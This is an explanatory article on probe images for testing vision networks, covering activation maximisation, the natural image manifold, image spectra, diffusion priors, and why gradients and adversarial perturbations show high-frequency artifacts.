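# Realistic and adversarial probe images for testing neural networks

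## Synthetic probes and the set of natural images

A probe image is an image synthesised to learn how a neural network behaves. The network being studied, called the tested network, is a vision network. It takes an image as an array of numbers and usually returns a probability for each class in a list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is an array of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes its outputs, called activations, to the next layer. Training sets the weights used in these computations but does not specify what any single activation should represent. Probe images are one way to find out what activations represent.

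A unit is any quantity inside the tested network that one can measure for a given image. It may be one neuron, a channel (the same detector applied at every position in the image), the score of a class, or a direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Write a(x) for the activation of the unit on image x. The network's operations are differentiable, so one can compute the gradient ∂a/∂x, a list of 150,528 numbers, each giving the rate at which the activation would rise if that one pixel value rose slightly. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed. Activation maximisation fixes the weights and adjusts the image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the update as

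xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · ∂a(xₜ)/∂x

where η is a step size that the researcher picks by trial. The procedure starts from a random image and stops after a set number of steps, or once the activation passes a threshold. Feature visualisation is the use of this procedure to show people what a unit responds to.

Maximising a class's score and maximising its probability produce different images. Maximising the score for "hartebeest" tends to raise the "impala" score too, sometimes by more, because the two antelopes look alike. Maximising the probability avoids this, since raising one class's probability lowers the others. However, *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make all the other classes less likely, and that the resulting pictures look worse.

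### What probes are for

People make probes to show what a unit responds to, to change a network's decisions, and to search for faults. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses one method for all three. For the first, it raises and lowers the activation of a neuron that earlier work had linked to the class "fiddler crab", and finds that the neuron responds to sand. For the second, it produces a counterfactual image, a realistic version of a given photograph that differs from it as little as possible but that the network puts in another class. For the third, it synthesises images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. One of these searches involved CLIP, a network that classifies images by comparing them with text, and produced images of stone bridges that CLIP classified as "steel arch bridge" and of spoons on wooden tables that it classified as "wooden spoon". CLIP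 then made the same errors on real photographs of the same kind.

An easier method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that excite the unit most. Neuroscientists worked this way in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat one image after another and found a brain cell that fired for edges at a certain angle. Nguyen and colleagues list three problems with this method. If a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, researchers cannot tell from that photograph alone whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. The most informative image may be missing from the collection. And if the unit responds to several things, the nine images that excite it most, which are the ones researchers usually look at, may all show the same one.

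*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates what causes a unit's activation from what merely occurs alongside the cause. This works because the gradient is zero for every pixel on which the unit does not depend. For example, a branch appears in the synthesised image only if adding one raises the activation.

The argument is good, but it covers less than it seems to. Each optimisation run produces a single extreme image, whereas a dataset contains many images that excite the unit to every degree. In the article's example, a unit's probe looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers optimised several probes to differ from one another as well as excite the unit, some had fur but no eyes. Photographs from the dataset supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

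A worse difficulty is that, without any constraint, the optimised image fills with fine patterning that excites the unit but looks unlike any photograph, partly because of how networks downsample their input. The usual remedy is a prior, which restricts the search to plausible images. But a prior learnt from photographs again ties together features that tend to occur together in them, such as birds and branches. Every method in this field falls somewhere between these two failures, and knowing exactly what "plausible" refers to helps to place each one.

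### The natural image manifold

Nearly all possible arrays of 150,528 numbers look like television static. Photographs are thought to lie in a thin, curved region among them, called the natural image manifold. A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space near each of its points, much as the earth's surface looks like a flat plane to someone standing on it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two reasons for believing that photographs come close to forming a manifold. Small changes in brightness or contrast turn one photograph into a nearby one without leaving the region, and pixels drawn at random almost never form a picture. The paper also calls the hypothesis controversial.

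Three notions hide in the phrase. There is the set of possible photographs, to which an array belongs if some camera pointed at some scene could record it. There is the density p(x), the probability per unit of volume around the image x. And there is the typical set, the images that make up most of what one gets by sampling. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use the definition from information theory: an image is typical if

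| −log p(x) − H | ≤ δ

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, and δ is a small tolerance. High density does not make an image typical. Samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on the all-grey image never look grey, although no image has a higher density than that centre.

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate p(x) for ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 grey pixels. The estimated entropy was equal to that of about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ equally likely images, out of some 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible arrays. However, the densities of individual test photographs differed by a factor of up to 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. This range makes the formal definition of typicality hard to apply, because it works best when almost all samples have nearly the same log-probability, as they do for a Gaussian. *Further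 Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) had already described the difficulty of extending typicality beyond simple distributions. For photographs, "typical" has to be used more loosely, to mean the images that sampling produces.

Some awkward images show how far apart the three notions are.

A uniform grey image just about belongs to the set of natural images, since a badly out-of-focus camera aimed at an evenly lit wall would record something very like it. Guth and colleagues' estimates place its density at the extreme upper end of the scale, but it is not at all typical. Nalisnick and colleagues report a similar case, in which a generator of clothing images assigned the all-black image the highest density of any input tested but was never seen to produce one.

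A cartoon is outside the set, but a photograph of a printed cartoon is inside it, which makes the set hard to use. Density largely measures how simple an image is, so a cartoon can have a high density despite being outside the set. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered image generators towards regions of high density and got cartoon-like drawings and blurred pictures with higher densities than ordinary samples, although the training data held no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density, and across faces with varying blur, density correlated at 97% with how small the file became under compression. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that a different type of generator also gave sketches a high likelihood.

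Sensor noise causes a different problem because every real photograph has some, and it varies independently from pixel to pixel. The set of actual camera outputs therefore extends a little way in every direction and is, strictly speaking, not thin. Pope and colleagues use this effect deliberately, adding noise from a d-dimensional space to a dataset to raise its dimension to at least d. The manifold is better understood as a region with a small thickness, whose dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. Slight noise is typical of photographs, but heavy noise greatly lowers an image's probability density.

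The last example is a photograph of an elephant in a kitchen, which belongs to the set because someone could take it. If one kitchen photograph in a billion contains an elephant, the density at such an image is lower by a factor of 10⁹ than at an equally detailed photograph of a kitchen without one. That factor is negligible next to a spread of 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, and repainting the kitchen wall from patterned to plain would change the density far more than removing the elephant. The total probability of all elephant-in-kitchen images is small, so a sampler will almost never produce one unprompted, but no density threshold could exclude them without also excluding ordinary kitchens.

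### How many dimensions, and how many pieces

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it. Pope and colleagues estimate it from the distances between neighbouring images. In d dimensions the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ, so when d is large the nearest neighbours of an image all lie at almost the same distance from it. With Tⱼ for the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, and k neighbours in all, the estimate at one image is

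d̂ = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, summing over j from 1 to k−1.

If three neighbours are at distances 9.0, 9.6 and 10.0, the logarithms of 10.0/9.0 and 10.0/9.6 are 0.105 and 0.041. Their mean is 0.073, and its reciprocal gives an estimate of 13.7. Neighbours at distances 3, 7 and 10 would give an estimate of about 1.3.

For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method estimated 7 to 13 dimensions, depending on k. It estimated 13 to 26 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, where each image consists of 150,528 numbers. To check the method, Pope and colleagues used a generator to make images with only ten inputs free to vary, and the estimates settled near ten.

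That check provides little evidence about what would happen if the true dimension were in the hundreds. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, tested two other neighbour-based methods on artificial data with a true dimension of 900 in a space of 1,024. They missed by 825 and 891, which puts their estimates near 75 and 9. The comparison did not include the estimator used for the ImageNet figures, but Osada expects all neighbour-based methods to degrade in the same way, because a finite sample in high dimensions contains no close neighbours.

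Other results also suggest that these estimates are fragile. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on the same images of the digit 1. Six gave values between 8 and 13, and one gave 85. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), evening out the contrast of ImageNet's koala photographs raised one estimate from 24.9 to 72.2 and another from 45.0 to 70.0. It seems safe to say that photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but the figure of 43 deserves much less trust.

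Natural images may also have no single dimension. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) object to treating images as one manifold, because a manifold has the same dimension everywhere, while a handwritten 8 can surely vary in more ways than a 1. They propose that images form several separate manifolds of different dimension. They found that dimension estimates differed widely between classes of the same dataset. In every dataset they subsampled except one of house numbers, the differences were larger than repeated subsampling could explain.

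The other part rests on a theorem that a generator mapping a connected space of inputs continuously to images can only cover a connected region. If the set of photographs consists of separate pieces, one generator per class should do better than a single generator using the same amount of computation. On CIFAR-10 it did, scoring 133.3 against 146.7 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. Splitting the data at random gave 154.7, so the gain did not come from having more generators. But on the house numbers the random split did at least as well as the split by class, and on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class, splitting by class gave much worse results, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the shortage of data.

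Guth and colleagues offer a reason to doubt that the pieces are separate. Lowering the contrast of any photograph raises its density, all the way to uniform grey. Any other photograph can then be faded in from grey, so a path of high density joins every pair. Whether photographs of dogs and of lorries are connected thus depends on whether grey counts as a photograph. There is stronger evidence that the dimension varies, and the two papers agree on this. The local dimension that Guth and colleagues measured ranged from close to zero for plain images to nearly all 4,096 for densely textured ones, and it also depended on the scale. This variation limits the use of density, because, as *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) points out, comparing density values between sets of different dimension is not meaningful.

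### Spatial frequency

One regularity of photographs is much easier to measure than any of this. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with a direction, a strength and a spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of light and shade, high frequencies carry edges, texture and grain. The power at a frequency is the squared strength of its wave. In photographs it falls steeply, roughly as

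S(f) = A / f²

with A a constant for overall contrast, as *Statistics of Deep Generated Images* (2017) states the rule. Doubling the frequency quarters the power. In an image 224 pixels wide the finest possible stripes, alternating from pixel to pixel, make 112 cycles, and the rule gives them about one 12,500th of the power of a wave with a single cycle.

*Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the finding back to 1987, and it has held up since. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) averaged 12,000 patches and found an exponent close to 2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. According to *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012), scenes that look nothing alike have almost the same curve, and even mammograms follow a power law, though usually a steeper one. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts a test in which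 the physicist Daniel Ruderman reduced every image to pure black and white, and the exponent that describes the scaling went from 0.19 to 0.20. One explanation for the scaling is that a scene is a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. Another is that near objects hide far ones.

At high frequencies, the curve reflects the camera as much as the scene. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) found an exponent of 2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies but attributed the shape at high frequencies to calibration, optical blur and processing. An image can also have the right spectrum without looking like a photograph, because the spectrum doesn't capture how the waves line up. Random noise filtered to the same slope, for example, looks like cloud. But a wrong spectrum is good evidence that an image did not come from a camera, and unconstrained probes usually have one because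 they contain too much fine patterning.

### Diffusion models

The prior that researchers now use most often is a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Its training starts by spoiling photographs. Take a clean image x₀, draw an array ε of random Gaussian noise of the same size, and mix them:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1−αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first noise level to nearly 0 at the last, where hardly anything of the photograph remains. (Karczewski and colleagues write α for what is √α here.) The network receives xₜ and the level t, and training reduces the squared difference between its output ε̂ and the noise ε that went in. Since the mixing formula is known, a prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image:

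x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1−αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

With αₜ = 0.25 and noise of 1.0, a pixel of value 0.6 becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.866 × 1.0 = 1.166. If the network predicts 0.9 for the noise, the predicted clean pixel is 0.773, so an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.17 in the image. At αₜ = 0.01, the same error in the noise would shift the pixel by 1.0, the full range from black to white. Many clean images could have produced a very noisy one, and the output that minimises squared error is their average, so x̂₀ is blurry early in the process.

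To make an image, one starts from pure noise and works back through the levels. The sampler that Augustin and colleagues use computes x̂₀ at each step and then mixes it with the predicted noise again, at the next lower level:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1−αₜ₋₁) · ε̂

This rule adds no randomness, so the starting noise and any text prompt fully determine the final image. Other samplers add new noise at every step.

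The spectrum of photographs explains the order in which the picture forms. Noise has equal power at all frequencies, while the power of a photograph falls as 1/f², so adding noise hides fine detail first. The frequency at which the noise and the photograph have equal power is proportional to √(αₜ/(1−αₜ)), and it drops by a factor of ten as αₜ falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Sampling reverses this process, so it settles the layout in its early steps and the texture in its late ones.

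A diffusion model can be used as a prior because its predicted noise, divided by −√(1−αₜ), estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images at that noise level. The score gives the direction in which xₜ would become more probable. Like the gradient of a unit in the tested network, it has one number per pixel value, so we can add the two, which is the basis of guidance.

A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. A separate encoder network turns each photograph into a smaller array, the diffusion model learns to denoise such arrays, and a decoder turns the finished array into pixels. Stable Diffusion also takes a text prompt, which enters the denoising network at every step. The compression saves computation but has two drawbacks for probes. The tested network takes pixels as input, so its gradient must pass back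 through the decoder, and the probes can only be images that the decoder can produce.

*When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) assumes that the data lie on a manifold and shows that, at a small noise level σ, the part of the score that depends on the manifold's shape is of order 1/σ², while the part that depends on the density along it is of order 1. At σ = 0.01, the first part is roughly ten thousand times larger, so a network with errors large enough to get the density wrong can still get the manifold right. When a diffusion model readily produces an image, that is therefore fair evidence that the image lies near the photographs the model learnt from, but much weaker evidence about how common such photographs are.

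## High-frequency artifacts in optimised images

An unconstrained probe is filled with grids, speckle and ripples a few pixels wide, known as high-frequency artifacts. According to *Feature Visualization*, if the optimisation runs for long enough, the image also shows something of what the unit detects, but the artifacts dominate. The article attributes the artifacts only partly to downsampling.

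Most of the later evidence comes from work on adversarial perturbations. These are small changes to an image, computed from the network, that alter the network's output while a person sees no relevant difference. Researchers compute them from the same kind of gradient as a probe but cap their size, usually by limiting how far any pixel value may move. A perturbation's spectrum is therefore good evidence about the gradient, but weaker evidence about finished probes, because a free probe has no cap and can move much further from its starting image.

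### Many tiny changes

The simplest unit is a linear one, whose activation is a weighted sum of its inputs, a(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Its gradient is the list of weights, whatever the image. Suppose every input moves by the same small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every input then pushes the activation in the same direction, and the total change is

Δa = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · n · m

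where n is the number of inputs and m the mean absolute weight. Take n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels and far too little to see. The activation moves by about 5.9. If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical change is then ε · √(Σwᵢ²), about 0.015 when all the weights have the same size. The ratio between the two is √n, or 388.

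*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the argument that a perturbation's effect on the activation can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even when the largest change to any single input stays fixed. The paper pointed out that a plain linear model with enough inputs therefore has adversarial perturbations too, although people had tended to blame them on the extreme non-linearity of neural networks.

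The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains adversarial changes geometrically. A linear classifier labels an image x by the sign of w·x, and the shortest change that brings x to the decision boundary has length |w·x|/‖w‖. If w points in a random direction, that length is about ‖x‖/√n, where n is the number of inputs. For 150,528 inputs, this is 0.26% of the length of x. Trained weights do not point in a random direction, so the figure is only illustrative. The textbook also requires the change to leave the image's true class the same. Such a change exists whenever the image is further from the true boundary than from the learnt one. It can also exist when the image is closer to the true boundary, if the two boundaries differ enough in direction.

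Deep networks are not linear, but many are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images divides into regions with a single linear formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found exactly where a straight line through an image crosses from one region to the next. Lines in the adversarial direction crossed far more boundaries than lines in random directions, and the paper concluded that the linear explanation was false. That conclusion seems too strong, because neighbouring regions can have nearly the same slope, in which case the small contributions still add up across them. But the crossings do mean that for a deep network the figure of 5.9 is an estimate for the first small step and may fail over longer distances.

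The argument so far doesn't imply that the pattern must be fine. The change follows the weights, so if neighbouring pixels had similar weights, the change would be smooth. Taking signs adds a little fine detail, as Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) note in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. The sign of a sine wave is a square wave, which has 19% of its power at higher multiples of the original frequency. But basic activation maximisation uses the gradient without taking signs, and its images are still fine-grained.

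One colour channel of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 frequency components, and only about 5% of them lie at or below 28 cycles per image, a quarter of the maximum of 112. If a gradient had no preference among frequencies, about 95% of its energy would lie above that point, and it would look like static. Real gradients often start out this way. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly untrained convolutional networks respond to each frequency in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, and found the curves mostly flat, with exceptions among the deeper networks. Photographs are unusual in that their power falls steeply with frequency, and no step of activation maximisation imposes that fall on the image, so fine patterning should be expected by default. This does not explain why the patterning often forms a regular grid, or why training does not remove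 it.

### The checkerboard

A convolutional layer slides a small filter of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time, so the output has half the width of the input.

Take a filter of width 3 and stride 2 on a single row of pixels. The first output reads pixels 0, 1 and 2, the next reads 2, 3 and 4, and the one after that reads 4, 5 and 6. Pixels 2 and 4 each feed two outputs, while pixels 3 and 5 feed one. The gradient at pixel i collects a term from every output j that the pixel feeds,

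∂a/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ · w₍ᵢ₋₂ⱼ₎

where gⱼ is the gradient at output j and the subscript of w says which of the filter's three weights applies. If all the weights and all the gⱼ are 1, the gradient along the row reads 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions the counts for rows and columns multiply, which gives lines of 4, 2, 4, 2 alternating with lines of 2, 1, 2, 1. A pixel that feeds four outputs thus gets four times the gradient of its diagonal neighbour, for no reason connected with what the picture shows.

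*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces the checkerboard patterns in generated images to deconvolution, the operation that image generators use to enlarge an image. It also points out that every gradient computation through a convolutional layer performs the same operation. The grid from the first layer with stride 2 repeats every two pixels, or 112 cycles across a 224-pixel image, a frequency at which photographs have hardly any power. Each further layer with stride 2 can add a coarser grid, so a network that halves the resolution five times, from 224 positions to 7, can leave patterns with periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels.

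With a filter of width 4 and stride 2, every pixel feeds the same number of outputs, two in a row and four in a plane, but the weights can still produce a grid. Even-numbered pixels receive w₀ + w₂ and odd-numbered ones w₁ + w₃, so the gradient is flat only if the two sums are equal. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a minimal example, a 2 by 2 filter with stride 2 in which three weights are 1 and one is −1. Every pixel feeds one output, yet the gradient is −1 at one pixel in four and 1 everywhere else. Conversely, a filter of width 3 with weights 1, 2, 1 gives a flat gradient despite the uneven count, so training could in principle find weights that avoid the grid. In the generators that Odena and colleagues examined, training rarely avoided it completely, and models with an even count often learnt weights that produced a milder grid.

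One of their experiments shows that a grid in the gradient ends up in images. In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to make images by following the gradient of another network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The experiment used a generator with no built-in tendency towards or against grids. When the discriminator's first layer had stride 2, the generated images had a strong pattern of period two, but when that layer was an ordinary convolution, the pattern was very mild.

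DeepDream optimises an image to excite a whole layer at once. When it applied the network at the same position in every step, the image developed severe grid artifacts. Shifting the position between steps reduced them because the grid then fell on different pixels each time. This suggests that the grid is so prominent in a finished probe because it stays in place and grows with every step, while the parts of the gradient that depend on the image change as the image changes.

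### Pooling

Pooling is another way to shrink an image, by combining each small block of values into one. Average pooling takes the mean, so in the backward pass each pixel in a block of four receives a quarter of the gradient. Max pooling keeps only the largest value, so if a block holds 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the pixel with 0.9 receives the whole gradient. The position of the largest value varies with the image, so the gradient forms an irregular speckle. Odena and colleagues suspected that max pooling caused the less orderly patterns they saw next to the grids.

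In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) followed the gradient back through ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and measured how steeply its power falls with frequency at each layer. The share of high frequencies jumped at every max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the jumps come from the architecture. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high-frequency power in the gradients. VGG16, an older network, showed the same pattern.

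Max pooling can't be the only cause, though, because Muzellec and colleagues report consistent results for two more recent designs that don't use it, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers with one shared set of weights, and then combines information from all the patches. The first two steps together are a convolution whose stride equals its width. Every pixel feeds the same number of outputs, but the same weights recur in every patch, as in the 2 by 2 example but on a larger scale. With patches 16 pixels wide, the grid has a period of 16 pixels, and any fine detail in the weights repeats in each cell.

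### Narrow filters and what training does with them

Striding and pooling explain how a gradient acquires fine patterns on its way back to the image, but not why a trained network is sensitive to fine detail. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, attribute this sensitivity to the narrowness of the filters.

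Their starting point is the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a filter that is narrow in space cannot be narrow in frequency. For a single row of N pixels the proof is short. The response of a filter with k weights to the frequency f is

ŵ(f) = Σ wₘzᵐ, with m from 0 to k−1 and z = e^(−2πif/N)

which is a polynomial in z of degree at most k−1. Such a polynomial has at most k−1 zeros, so the filter can be blind to at most k−1 of the N frequencies. On a row of 32 pixels, a filter of width 3 responds to at least 30 of the 32. A filter as wide as the row can be a pure wave that responds to nothing else.

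However, a weak response may not matter much. The blurring filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ keeps half the amplitude of a wave that repeats every four pixels, but ten such filters in a row keep only about a thousandth of it. A deep network made of narrow filters could therefore filter out fine detail. Whether it does depends on training, so the explanation needs a claim about what training tends to produce.

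A large network can fit its training images in many ways. The implicit bias of an architecture is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others, even though the training objective doesn't require them. In 2018 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues proved such a bias for linear networks with L layers. If the layers are fully connected, so that every output has its own weight for every input, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the layers are convolutions with filters as wide as the image, training instead favours solutions that rely on few frequencies, and this preference is stronger with more layers. Their theorem doesn't specify which frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that narrow filters shift the preference towards high frequencies, and they prove a version of this for linear networks. They also trained networks on grey versions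 of the CIFAR-10 photographs with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide. High frequencies made up a larger share of what networks with narrower filters learnt, and the difference was bigger in deeper networks.

In their most telling experiment, they drew a fixed random pattern for each of the ten classes, confined it to a ring of low, medium or high frequencies, and added it to every photograph of that class in both the training and test sets. A network that learns to detect the pattern can classify every image without using the object. To make the task as hard as possible in each ring, they made the pattern a thousand times weaker in the high ring than in the low one. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for linear networks with three hidden layers. Locally connected layers use the same narrow filters as local convolutions but have separate weights at every position.

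| Type of layer | No signal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local convolution | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Locally connected | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Full-width convolution | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected | 41 | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |

These networks reach about 41% with no signal, so a score of 41% in the last column means that the network didn't use the signal. The result is persuasive because all the networks are linear. A fully connected linear network can represent any linear function of the pixels, including the one that the local convolutions learnt, which scores 98.5%. Training didn't find that function, which suggests that the networks differ in which solutions training tends to find.

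The locally connected network is a control. Its filters are just as narrow, but it reached only 54.7%, and the adversarial perturbations computed from it had less energy at high frequencies. So narrow filters alone are not enough, and sharing one filter across all positions also matters. The local convolutions scored 53.6% with a single hidden layer, which fits the claim that depth strengthens the effect.

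The evidence for non-linear networks is less direct. In a related test, Ortega Caro and colleagues scattered the signal over a random fifth of all frequencies. A non-linear network with local convolutions went from 57% to 99%, one with full-width convolutions from 52% to 80%, and a fully connected one from 49% to 60%. The ranking is the same, but a scattered signal doesn't isolate high frequencies. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the architectures did not differ in this way, presumably because digits contain little useful high-frequency detail to learn.

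Vision transformers make few of these assumptions. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 to about 80% accuracy and compared them with a ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet50) whose training they had stopped at a similar accuracy. The transformers' perturbations had more energy at low frequencies, particularly with large patches. Giving every patch its own weights in the first layer, which removes the most obvious convolution, shifted the perturbations to even lower frequencies. The attacks still succeeded on between 99.7% and 100% of the test images.

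The journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), extended the comparison to pretrained ImageNet models. It measured the half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. Purely convolutional networks had the highest half-power frequencies, vision transformers had the lowest, and hybrids of the two were in between.

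### Is "adversarial" the same as "high-frequency"?

For some years, many researchers treated adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise almost by definition. This seemed plausible because people can't see the perturbations and are bad at seeing fine detail, and because early defences that blurred or compressed the image appeared to work. Maiya and colleagues objected that most of this evidence came from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

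Maiya and colleagues trained the same architecture, a ResNet18, on different datasets. The gradients of the attack lay towards the high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but in the low and middle range on ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet. Networks trained on the larger datasets also relied more on low frequencies. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues add that people cannot see low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets, which undercuts the original reason for expecting attacks to use high frequencies, namely that people would not notice them.

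These findings are compatible with those of Caro and colleagues, who compared architectures on the same data. A convolutional network's perturbations can be finer than a transformer's on every dataset and still be fairly coarse on ImageNet.

The frequencies at which a network is vulnerable depend on how it was trained as well as what it was trained on. In adversarial training, researchers compute new perturbations throughout training and teach the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared three ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, one trained normally, one on images without their high frequencies, and one adversarially. Perturbations of the normally trained network did most of their damage at high frequencies. Perturbations of the adversarially trained network were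 mostly low-frequency, as Maiya and colleagues had also found.

A network can rely on low frequencies and still be easy to attack, so this reliance does not explain why adversarial training works. The network trained on filtered images classified 92% of normal test images correctly but only 0.05% of attacked ones, compared with 82% and 52% for the adversarially trained network. The perturbations for the filtered-image network had moved to the low frequencies it relied on. Huang and colleagues conclude that an attack with full access to a network finds whichever frequencies the network is sensitive to. If that is right, the spectrum of a perturbation shows which frequencies the network is sensitive to but little about how sensitive it is.

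### Sensitivity that follows the data

Godfrey and colleagues offer a rival account, in which the data do most of the work. They analyse a linear convolutional network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In frequency space a convolution becomes a multiplication, so each frequency has its own weight. For a single layer, the network's sensitivity to a frequency f comes out as approximately

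v̂(f) = v̂₀(f) · τ(f) / (τ(f) + λ)

where v̂₀ is the sensitivity that training would produce without the penalty, λ is the strength of the penalty, and τ(f) is the variance of the training images at that frequency. The penalty costs least at frequencies where the images vary a lot. Suppose τ(f) = 1/f², as it roughly is for photographs, and λ = 0.001. The network then keeps 99.9% of its unpenalised sensitivity at 1 cycle, 91% at 10 cycles and 9% at 100 cycles. Networks trained on photographs should therefore be most sensitive to low frequencies.

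To test the theory, they trained networks on photographs from which they had removed the low frequencies. As predicted, the networks' sensitivity moved towards the middle frequencies that remained. In several families of networks, it followed the spectrum of the data more closely when there were more layers or a stronger penalty. But the theory did not account for the networks' continued sensitivity to the very lowest frequencies, which were absent from the training images. Its predictions could also fail in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are used in most modern architectures. They also failed when the training objective was contrastive, which means that the network learns to place matching items close together instead of predicting labels.

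The two accounts are partly compatible. The formula assumes filters as wide as the image, so it cannot capture any effect of narrow ones, but it fits part of the planted-signal experiment rather well. The signal in the high ring was extremely weak, so its variance was tiny, and a network that gives little weight to low-variance frequencies should miss it. The full-width and fully connected networks did miss it, while the networks with local convolutions, which the formula does not cover, detected it. A reasonable reading is that the spectrum of the data sets the general trend, and that narrow shared filters shift sensitivity towards fine detail wherever it helps with the task.

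Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how papers measure sensitivity. Godfrey and colleagues report the average sensitivity per frequency component, while other papers add up the energy in a whole band. High-frequency bands contain many more components than low-frequency ones, so a network can be less sensitive to each high frequency than to each low one and still have most of its gradient's energy at high frequencies.

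### Current architectures

Newer work studies transformers and vision-language models, and its results are not entirely consistent. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed everything above a certain frequency from adversarially perturbed images, then raised that limit step by step. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the perturbed images first climbed to around 40%, as the pictures became recognisable, then fell to zero as the high frequencies returned. When only low frequencies remained, these networks were nearly as accurate on perturbed images as on clean ones, whereas for three kinds of transformer the two accuracies already differed by 10 to 20 points. The same contrast between convolutional networks and transformers appeared on two other datasets and with four attack methods.

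Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, seem to find the opposite in CLIP, although the versions they studied are also vision transformers. In four of these versions, 89% to 95% of the gradient's energy lay at middle and high frequencies. A low-frequency attack had to change pixels by up to 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did with 2/255, and the larger change left visible waves in the image.

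The energy figures are less striking than they look. If "low" means up to 30 cycles per image, as in one of the band-limited attacks, the low band contains only 5.6% of a 224-pixel image's frequency components. A gradient with its energy spread evenly across all components would have 94% of it outside that band, so CLIP's gradient is close to flat and, if anything, leans slightly towards low frequencies. It still has far more fine detail than a photograph, which by the 1/f² rule would have less than a third of its power above 30 cycles. The eightfold difference in attack strength is better evidence that CLIP is especially vulnerable at higher frequencies.

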